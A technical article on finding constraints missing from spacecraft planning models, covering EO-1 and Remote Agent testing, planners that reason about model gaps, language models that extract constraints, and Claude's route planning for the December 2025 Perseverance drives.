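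Comparing the planner's schedules with the operators' sequences was the team's best method for finding constraints that operators follow out of habit. On the invented spacecraft, a planner that schedules work as early as possible would start imaging immediately after a pass, while the operators' sequences would always show a gap of at least 20 minutes. The modeller could notice this pattern even if nobody remembered the rule. She could then ask the operators a specific question about the gap, which is far easier to answer than a request for every rule they follow.

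The comparison can reveal only constraints that affected the requests in the sample. Suppose a constraint matters in one request out of 200, and the planner breaks it whenever it matters. The probability that 50 randomly chosen past requests include at least one such case is

$$1-0.995^{50} \approx 0.22$$

so the team would probably miss it. The planner might also agree with the operators by luck, as it would if it scheduled imaging as late as possible.

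Too many disagreements can also be a problem. There are often several equally good ways to order a day's work, and the planner may choose a different one from the operators. Somebody has to decide which differences reflect a real limit, and an operator saying "we always do it that way" doesn't settle that. If the modeller turns every difference into a constraint, the planner can only imitate past plans, but if she dismisses any that nobody can explain, she may discard the 20-minute wait, whose cause is unknown.

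Cichy's team needed several rounds of comparison before they were satisfied with the model. The paper does not report how many differences they found or how many came from missing constraints, so it is hard to judge how well the method worked.

Human plans also become scarce once an automated planner takes over. The software on Earth Observing One became the satellite's main operations system in November 2004, and automating much of the planning and commanding saved over $1 million a year. A team that automates this work no longer writes its own plan for each new request. It may be worth continuing to plan some days by hand, particularly when the mission takes on a new kind of work.

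### Simulators and independent checkers

Earth Observing One's developers, like Remote Agent's, had too many possible cases to test. They estimated that giving each parameter just two values, one normal and one representing a failure, would produce $2^{36}$ cases, or more than 68 billion. Instead of testing them all, they started from a typical scenario and varied it at random, mostly within the range they expected but sometimes far outside it. In six months they simulated more than six years of operations.

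On the faster computers, the simulator checked each activity against the constraints in the planner's model, so it could not detect a constraint that the model lacked. The team also built a separate safety monitor, which read the actual commands that the software sent. Its programmers worked without knowledge of the planner's model. But the monitor's rules came from the same safety and model reviews as the planner's, so it could catch a mistake in how a rule was coded, but not a rule that the reviews had missed.

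Some of the checks in the layer below the planner were even less independent, because the team generated them automatically from the planner's model. In one of the paper's examples, the text and the code comments say that an instrument's cover must be open during a calibration, but the code requires it to be closed. The generated check also requires it to be closed, so the two layers would match even if both were wrong.

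The final tests used a more detailed simulator called Virtual Satellite. Its developers had built it independently, and it modelled systems and resources that the other two layers did not. Such a simulator can expose an unwritten constraint if it models the constraint's physical cause. For instance, a simulator that calculated the temperature of Deep Space 1's camera could show the camera cooling each time Remote Agent switched it off, although no rule mentioned this. An engineer would still have to check the temperature and know what was too cold for the camera.

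Simulation cannot reproduce a cause that nobody understands, such as whatever reset the camera in the invented example. It also cannot reveal why an operator keeps extra charge in the battery if the reason has to do with how people work.

The most realistic test equipment is usually also scarce. Remote Agent's developers shared theirs with the rest of the mission, and it could not run faster than real time. They completed only ten tests in four weeks on one of the best test systems, and they ran just two on the most realistic one. They used this equipment mainly for the scenarios they expected to fly, so the tests were unlikely to show what would happen in unusual ones.

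### Comparing predictions with what happened

A spacecraft sends telemetry, or measurements of its own condition, to Earth. When these measurements differ from the model's predictions, the model may be missing something. Before giving the planner control, Cichy's team used old telemetry to match past commands with the changes that followed on the satellite, then compared these with the planner's predictions.

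They also introduced the software gradually. It took a calibration image in October 2003 and made its first science observation three months later. Chien and colleagues explain that they could accept more risk because the satellite had already completed its main mission. A team with a new spacecraft may be much less willing to learn from mistakes in flight.

Flight experience revealed two problems. If the plan had an instrument switching on at 10:00, the executing software sometimes had to send the command a little early. The planner then counted the instrument's power twice, once as measured and again as predicted from 10:00 onwards. In the worst case, it would cancel later activities to fix a power shortage that did not exist. Controllers also sometimes commanded the satellite directly from the ground, causing changes in its state that the planner could not explain. Both problems wasted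 opportunities but did not endanger the satellite, and they show how telemetry can expose a gap between a model and how a mission runs.

This comparison becomes harder when the planner is on board. With an ordinary command sequence, engineers know in advance what the spacecraft should do and when. In *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) report on a two-year JPL study of how ground teams would work with spacecraft that make their own plans. They point out that a small difference in conditions can lead the planner to a completely different but still acceptable plan. A departure from the expected activities is therefore no longer a clear sign of trouble.

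The planner can even mask a problem. If a battery is weakening, the planner may schedule fewer observations, and the mission appears to be going well because the spacecraft completes them all. Operators need to examine the battery as well as the list of completed activities. Castano and colleagues propose a tool that reconstructs what the planner did and compares the expected conditions with the actual ones. They also recommend a new role, the autonomy engineer, who understands both the planner and traditional operations and can explain one in terms of the other.

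Vaquero and colleagues describe how a team using the related JPL framework for giving spacecraft goals could simulate many possible outcomes before sending the goals. After the plan has run, engineers would compare the telemetry with only the simulations in which similar events occurred. That way, they would not blame the model for failing to predict an event that only some simulations included. But the simulations vary only what users choose to vary. If nobody suspects that the time since a radio pass can cause the camera to reset, the simulations will not include that reset.

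Vaquero and colleagues also note that missions rarely record how their goals relate to one another. Teams work this out through discussion and negotiation. An operator might mention an unwritten constraint during these discussions, so a mission that replaces them with software for entering goals could lose that information without anyone noticing. The JPL framework lets scientists and engineers examine predicted outcomes and revise the goals together, which should preserve some of that discussion.

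Castano and colleagues tried their approach with spacecraft operators in a several-day exercise, using mock-ups of the tools and an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. They concluded that operators could command the spacecraft effectively and interpret its decisions with confidence. They do not report testing whether the operators could find a constraint that was missing from the model. An exercise could test this by removing a known constraint from the model without telling the participants and measuring how long they take to notice.

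Telemetry can reveal effects that nobody anticipated, as when Perseverance's team discovered how often the rover was using its wheel brakes. But it can do so only after a plan has run, and only if the effect changes something the spacecraft measures. On the invented spacecraft, if an early image happened to succeed, its telemetry would match the prediction exactly.

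## Can a planner learn, ask about or allow for missing constraints?

Testing and review miss some constraints, so researchers have looked for ways to plan with a model they know is incomplete. A planner can favour plans that would still work if a suspected constraint turned out to be real. It can also ask an expert whether the constraint is real, or look for signs of a constraint in plans people made earlier. More recently, researchers have used language models to turn written requirements into constraints. Almost all the experiments used puzzles, simulators or written benchmarks. The main exception is a pair of drives on Mars in December 2025.

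### Planning around suspected gaps

DeFault, a planner by Weber and Bryce, needs a model in which somebody has listed the possible preconditions and effects of each action. It assumes that these uncertainties will resolve in the plan's favor. As it builds the plan, it works out which combinations of wrong assumptions would make each step fail.

Suppose the invented spacecraft's plan warms up the camera and then takes an image while the data recorder is busy. The modeller has listed three doubts:

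- $x$: imaging requires an idle recorder
- $y$: warming up the camera leaves the battery less than full
- $z$: imaging requires a full battery

The plan fails if

$$x \lor (y \land z)$$

Neither battery doubt alone makes the plan fail, but both together do. There are eight possible combinations of the three doubts, and the plan fails in five of them: the four in which $x$ is real, and the one in which only $y$ and $z$ are real.

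With thousands of doubts, counting every failing combination takes too long. DeFault can instead count the minimal sets of doubts that would make the plan fail, which here are $\{x\}$ and $\{y, z\}$. It gives the most weight to the sets with the fewest doubts, because a doubt that can make the plan fail by itself does so in half of all combinations, while a pair does so in only a quarter.

Weber and Bryce tested DeFault on four kinds of puzzle, with up to 10,000 doubts in a problem. In one kind, a traveller carries treasure over bridges, and a troll under a bridge may take it all. In another, each module of a printer accepts only certain paper sizes, which its documentation does not fully list. The simplest form of DeFault counts only doubts that can ruin a plan by themselves. Compared with a version that ignored the doubts, it found the more reliable plan 629 times and the less reliable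 one 155 times. But it solved only 1,075 problems, while the other version solved 1,751.

Each run had up to 20 minutes on a 3 GHz processor. Earth Observing One's onboard planner had far less computing power, so a mission like that would have had to do this kind of reasoning on the ground.

Nguyen and colleagues use existing software for a similar purpose by translating doubts about the model into doubts about the starting state. For each doubt, they add a hidden fact that is true or false from the start and never changes. An action's effects then depend on these hidden facts, so an action with three doubts needs $2^3 = 8$ sets of effects. A planner designed for uncertain starting states searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least the required probability. A plan's probability of reaching the goal in this translated problem equals its robustness in the original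 model.

One of their tests involved two satellites whose instruments had lenses made of different materials. Any material might have a flaw that spoiled every image taken through it. With four materials, the results fit chances of a good image of 25, 30, 35 and 40 per cent:

| Required robustness | Materials needed | Best robustness with that many | Actions in the plan | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
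| 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.2 s |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.61 | 37 | 94 s |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.73 | 53 | 462 s |

For example, the best two materials both fail with probability $0.6 \times 0.65 = 0.39$, so at least one works with probability 0.61. No plan could reach 0.8, because even using all four materials gives a probability just under that.

The extra actions prepare another instrument and take the picture again. This makes sense when a flawed lens only spoils an image, but a backup cannot undo damage. DeFault is better suited to safety in this respect because it counts a plan as failed as soon as any action breaks a precondition.

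Both methods depend on somebody correctly listing what the model might be missing. Sreedharan (2016), in *An Investigation of Topics in Model-Lite Planning and Multi-Agent Planning*, points out that a modeller may not even know that an action's definition is incomplete.

### Asking an expert

Weber and Bryce paired DeFault with Goalie, a program that carries out DeFault's plans and learns from the results. If an action changes anything, Goalie treats it as successful and rules out any possible precondition that was unmet at the time. This is correct in their puzzles, where an action with an unmet precondition does nothing. But on the invented spacecraft, a single image that happened to succeed five minutes after a pass would lead Goalie to wrongly rule out the 20-minute wait.

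Weber (2012), in *Planning, Acting, and Learning in Incomplete Domains*, describes a version of Goalie that asks an expert before it acts. It makes a plan, finds the sets of doubts that would make the plan fail, and gives each doubt $f$ a score:

$$\text{score}(f) = \sum_{\delta \,\ni\, f} \frac{1}{|\delta|^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is one of those sets and $|\delta|$ is the number of doubts in it. In the earlier example, the recorder doubt $x$ scores 1 and the battery doubts score ¼ each, so Goalie asks about the recorder first. If the expert says the recorder must be idle, the plan is certain to fail and Goalie looks for another. If not, it asks whether the warm-up drains the battery. If the answer is no, it doesn't need to ask whether imaging requires a full battery. Goalie continues until it has a plan that is sure to work if the answers are right, and it asks only about actions in its plans.

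This can save an expert a lot of time. On a bartering puzzle with relatively few doubts, asking about everything took an average of 233 questions and solved 321 problems, while the scoring method took 3.7 questions and solved 318. On the printer puzzle with the most doubts, asking about everything took 145 questions and solved 150 problems, while the scoring method took about 18 questions but solved only 80.

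Weber's expert was part of the simulator and always gave the right answer. A real operator might not know the answer, or might say yes out of habit. Like Bonasso and Boddy's fixed questions, Goalie's are at least specific, and they also depend on what could go wrong with a particular plan.

An operator can also help by judging examples, without stating any rule. In constraint acquisition, a program starts with a large library of candidate constraints and narrows it down. If the operator accepts an example, the program discards every candidate that the example violates. If she rejects one, at least one of the violated candidates must be real. *Constraint Acquisition via Partial Queries* (Bessiere et al., 2013) describes a program that then asks about smaller and smaller parts of the rejected example until it finds the constraint responsible. The number of questions grows only logarithmically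 with the size of the example.

On the invented spacecraft, the program could show the operator an image scheduled 30 minutes after a pass, then one at 15 minutes, and so on. Any of 12 possible start times could be the earliest acceptable one, or none might be acceptable. Four yes-or-no answers can tell these 13 possibilities apart because $2^4 = 16$. The operator would not have to remember why she waits, or that she has a rule at all. But the program could find the limit only if its library included constraints on the time since a pass.

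### Learning from plans that people made

Sharma and colleagues' program does not need a list of doubts. It compares a person's plan with the best-scoring plan it can find for the same task. If the person's plan scores worse, the program treats its own model as incomplete.

In one example, a robot packs items into as few boxes as possible. A person opens a second box instead of stacking one item on another in the first. The robot's model does not include fragility, so the second box is unnecessary according to that model. The program then adds an unnamed property to the model, as a precondition or effect of various actions, and looks for the smallest change that would make the person's plan optimal. Usually several changes would work, so the program plans for all the resulting models at once, much as Nguyen and colleagues do.

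To test this, they deleted up to three facts from models of planetary rovers and gold mining. The planner failed every test problem with the damaged models and solved every one after learning from two to six demonstrations. They gave the program enough demonstrations in each case for all the tests to succeed, so the experiment shows that recovery is possible, but not how often it would happen with whatever records a mission has. With three facts missing from the rover model, the search covered 1,175,000 candidate models and took about seven hours.

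The method also assumes that people plan optimally. If operators avoid something out of habit, the program will account for the less efficient plan by inferring a constraint that doesn't exist. It can also miss real constraints. These experiments measured plans only by their number of actions, and a 20-minute wait adds none, so the program would detect the wait only if someone had set it to count time as well.

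Sreedharan combines past plans with a list of preconditions and effects that may or may not belong in the model. In a puzzle about air travel, he listed 19, which gave $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ possible versions of the model. Fifteen successful plans cut these to 1,024. For instance, one listed possibility was that boarding a plane makes it leave the city. A past plan ruled this out because the plane took off from that city after boarding. With the smaller set of models, the planner found more reliable plans in 9 of 15 problems.

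Sreedharan notes that successful plans can never rule out a model that merely lacks a real precondition. They do not rule out the correct model either. If the modeller of the invented spacecraft listed every condition that might matter to imaging, including the time since the last pass, thousands of past images would rule out many of them. The 20-minute wait would stay on the list, because operators have never broken it, and a planner that seeks robust plans would tend to respect it.

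This is probably the best way for software to preserve an unwritten constraint that nobody can explain, but it also preserves coincidences. If a heater happened to be off during every past image, the planner would try to keep it off during future ones.

### When an action never appears in the records

Inverse constraint learning treats absence itself as evidence. Scobee and Sastry (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that they know what people are trying to achieve, and look for behaviour that would have helped but never occurs. They tested the idea on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. If an unconstrained person would have done something with probability $m$ on each occasion, and nobody did it on $n$ independent occasions, then the records are

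$$\frac{1}{(1-m)^n}$$

times as likely if a constraint forbids it as they are if people were free to do it.

Suppose an archive holds 5,000 command sequences from an invented spacecraft, and none of them runs the spectrometer while the radio is transmitting. This could be a rule, if operators know that the radio disturbs the spectrometer. It could be a habit, if an early engineer scheduled the spectrometer after the radio pass in a template that everyone has copied since. Or operators may always have been free to overlap the two and seldom had any reason to.

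The number 5,000 is misleading, because most of those sequences had no use for an overlap. Suppose it would have been useful in only 40 of them, and that operators who were free to use it would have done so a quarter of the time. The chance that they would never have done it is $0.75^{40}$, or about 1 in 100,000. If it would have been useful only four times, the chance is $0.75^4$, or about 32 per cent. Suppose also that, before looking at the archive, an engineer gives the rule a 10 per cent chance, the habit 30 per cent and a lack of need 60 per cent. Bayes' rule then gives:

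| Explanation | Before looking | After 4 useful occasions | After 40 useful occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 10% | 17% | 25% |
| Habit | 30% | 51% | 75% |
| Lack of need | 60% | 32% | Under 0.01% |

After 40 occasions, a program could be almost certain that something stopped operators from overlapping the two activities, but the odds would still be three to one that it was a habit rather than a rule. More sequences of the same kind would not change those odds, because the overlap would never appear in either case.

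Other evidence could help distinguish between these explanations. If operators once gave up a valuable observation to avoid the overlap, they probably had a reason. If overlaps were common until an anomaly and then stopped, that suggests a rule. So does a second team avoiding the overlap without ever having used the template. A draft from which a reviewer removed an overlap would be stronger evidence, especially with a comment attached, but many archives hold only the final sequences, as the Spirit and Opportunity team's apparently did. Engineers could also run the spectrometer next to a transmitting radio on the ground, which might show whether the limit was real even if nobody remembered it.

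### What language models can extract from text

Some of that evidence is in prose, such as reviewers' comments and anomaly reports, which language models can read. These models can also turn a clear requirement into a constraint that software can enforce. In *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models* (2026), a model translates a written mission requirement into a mathematical expression and then into code that a trajectory program uses. The test was a preliminary case study of one spacecraft approaching another.

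Language models vary widely in how often they succeed at writing whole planning models. In *AlgoPilot* (2026), GLM-5 succeeded on 47 to 55 per cent of planning tasks and Qwen3-Coder on fewer than 8 per cent. Qwen3-Coder usually failed because it wrote Python code instead of the planning language. Stronger language models have come out since and would probably succeed more often.

The kinds of failure matter more here than the rates. The planner never found a valid but incorrect plan in the failed tasks. Every error was obvious because either the model's output was malformed or the planner could not solve the problem. This is encouraging, but a test like this can reveal a missing constraint only if the person who wrote the correct answer knew about it. Some benchmarks also make the task easier. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026), the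 text given to the language model can include descriptions of each action's preconditions and effects. Turning those descriptions into a formal model is useful, but it is closer to translating stated rules than to discovering missing ones.

Automatic correction tends to focus on obvious errors. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) describes a system that revises a generated model when it contains a syntax error or when a planner fails to find a plan. A model that lacks a constraint can pass both checks. A system that revises the model until the planner succeeds might even remove a correct constraint that prevented it from finding a plan.

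Examples of bad plans can help if a team has them. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* reports that the best language model it tested repaired damaged planning models more accurately than a conventional program, scoring 0.87 against 0.49 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken repairs. The repaired models passed an average of 82 per cent of the tests, but only 6 per cent on one puzzle. Including the test plans in the language model's input raised the best average to 92 per cent. A team could use such a tool to suggest repairs but could not rely on it to rule out every known bad plan.

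Language models can also fail to report that a request doesn't fit the planning model. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), some wrote a formal goal even when the planning language could not properly express the request or the goal was impossible. A language model might therefore turn a spacecraft instruction such as "don't image too soon after a pass" into something that looks like a constraint but has a different meaning.

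*GUIDE* (2026) describes a system in which a language model controls a simulated spacecraft that has to approach a target while avoiding a guard. After failed runs, the model writes new rules. Each rule includes the conditions under which it applies, the model's explanation of the failure and a list of the runs the rule is based on, so an engineer can check it against the evidence. But the system needs failures to learn from, and outside a simulator a failure could mean losing the spacecraft.

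There seem to be no published error rates for extracting constraints from a real mission's flight rules, anomaly reports or operator logs. The closest evidence comes from an assistant that explains plans for a simulated lunar rover. In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model access to mission documents, the planner's code and results, and tools for running the planner again. A second language model judged 90.9 per cent of its responses faithful to the planner's outputs, compared with 26.7 per cent when the first model had neither documents nor tools. When the two models swapped roles, the figures were 65.3 and 23.4 per cent, so the exact numbers depend a good deal on which models a team uses.

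One of the assistant's weak points was tacking. The Sun is always low near the Moon's poles, and driving straight towards or away from it causes problems for the rover's cameras. The rover has to zigzag instead, like a sailing boat heading into the wind. The simulator included tacking, but the documents that the assistant retrieved did not discuss it. Ho and colleagues suggest improving the answers on such topics through sessions with the science team. A language model can thus have difficulty explaining even a constraint already built into the software if nobody has described it in words.

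### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

The most realistic test so far is the pair of drives that Perseverance made on 8 and 10 December 2025 along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude. According to NASA JPL, the model analysed high-resolution orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features. It then produced a continuous path with waypoints, the fixed points at which the rover takes up new instructions.

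Claude needed more than images to plan the route, and Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL uses for its rovers.

Neither account lists what the engineers' experience included. The engineers may have written down habits that had never appeared in a document, in which case preparing the model's instructions captured some unwritten constraints. Or they may have supplied mostly existing guides and old routes. Nobody has published a comparison of Claude's routes with and without this material, which would show how much it mattered.

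Engineers used JPL's simulation to check the rover's projected positions and look for hazards. The drivers then made changes that Anthropic calls minor, such as dividing the route through a narrow corridor between sand ripples more finely than Claude had. The rover also had AutoNav, its own system for steering around obstacles between waypoints. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve their route-planning time.

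The two drives show that a language model can produce a route that experienced drivers will accept with small corrections, but they are weak evidence about missing constraints. Two successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78 per cent, at which two successes in a row would still occur about 5 per cent of the time ($(1-0.78)^2 \approx 0.05$). The simulation and the drivers' review are better grounds for confidence than the number of successes. The model's task was also narrow. Since September 2025, Perseverance's drivers had begun the first movement after a nap in a special mode to spare the wheel brakes. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Claude had to know about this or the drivers took care of it themselves.

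### Could a model infer a constraint that left no trace?

A language model can recover a constraint that has left some trace in text or data. The invented camera's 20-minute wait isn't written in any document, but it shows in the timing of every past image, so a model with the command logs could find it. Other constraints leave no trace. Suppose that imaging during a thruster firing would damage the camera. One engineer heard this from the manufacturer years ago, and the mission has never had a reason to do both at once.

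A second spacecraft could have the same documents, logs and telemetry, but a camera that can safely take images during a firing. A model that receives the same information about both spacecraft has no basis for answering differently. If it answers that the combination is dangerous, it is right about the first and wrong about the second. If it answers at random, it will also be right half the time on average. A more capable model would do no better, because nothing in the information it receives distinguishes the two spacecraft.

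A language model could still ask a good question, because it was trained on text about many other spacecraft. Thrusters can contaminate optics or shake an instrument, so it might suggest asking the manufacturer about both spacecraft. Similarly, a model reviewing Deep Space 1's six-day test might well have asked how cold the camera would get when Remote Agent switched it off. That question would have required general engineering knowledge, not that mission's records. Such knowledge would help much less with the invented camera's reset, whose cause nobody knows.

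*OrbitTAMP* (2026) observes that ordinary-language commands for spacecraft manoeuvres usually give only part of what a planner needs, and that filling in the rest takes expertise in mission design. A model can supply the expertise common to many missions, but for anything specific to one spacecraft it needs a record or a person who knows.

A mission could test how well a model finds missing constraints. Engineers could take a set of flight rules and remove every mention of them from the documents they give the model. The rules would need to be unpublished, since the model might remember published ones from its training. For half of the rules, the engineers would also remove any sequences in the command logs that revealed the rule. They would then ask the model what was missing and count the rules it recovered and its false suggestions. If it did well only when the logs were intact, it would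 be learning from this mission's behaviour. Any rules it recovered without the revealing sequences would have to come from general knowledge or luck. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a real mission.

### How far to trust an inferred constraint

The main argument for using inferred constraints is that ignoring a real constraint is often much worse than obeying a false one. The first mistake may destroy an instrument, while the second may waste an observation. Software can also search every command sequence and anomaly report that a mission has kept, which no engineer has time to do.

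Caution does not require much certainty. Suppose the chance that a constraint is real is $p$, that breaking a real one causes harm with probability $q$, and that the harm would cost $H$ hours of observing. Obeying it costs $c$ hours each time. The team should obey if

$$p\,q\,H > c$$

The spectrometer rule has a 25 per cent chance of being real. If an overlap would gain one hour, but breaking a real rule had a 1 per cent chance of losing 2,000 hours of observations, the expected loss would be $0.25 \times 0.01 \times 2{,}000 = 5$ hours, more than the hour gained, and the team should avoid the overlap. If the worst outcome were a reset that lost two hours, the expected loss would be at most half an hour, and the team could reasonably try it.

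The argument against is that extra constraints can do harm. A planner with hundreds of inferred rules may find no plan when the spacecraft most needs one. In the earlier emergency, a rule against running a heater on a low battery would have let a fuel valve freeze. Inferred rules also tend to turn old habits into permanent limits, and a language model can attach a convincing explanation to a rule that has no basis. Once that explanation is in the planning model, a later engineer may mistake it for the result of an analysis.

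Recording each rule's source alongside it would reduce this danger. *Ground-Side Mission Plan Compilation with Policy-as-Code Guardrails for Cloud-Native Satellite Platforms* (2026) labels ten rules for checking satellite plans by source: four come directly from the platform's documents, and the developers imposed the other six. A mission could add a label for rules that software inferred, with links to the sequences or reports behind them. ConFRM's designers proposed similar links to the sources of flight rules.

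Somebody also has to decide what the planner may do with a rule it has inferred. The survey *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a language model only propose actions, that conventional software check whether they are physically feasible, and that flight software or operators give final approval. Approval should depend on safety categories that people set in advance, not on the model's judgement at the time. These checks will still miss any constraint that nobody has added to them, so a language model may be more useful for suggesting constraints to add than for planning actions.

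Removing a constraint by inference is much riskier than adding one, as the example of Goalie and the lucky early image shows. A team could let software add temporary restrictions by itself, as long as operators can override them in an emergency, but require an engineer to approve any change that gives the planner more freedom.
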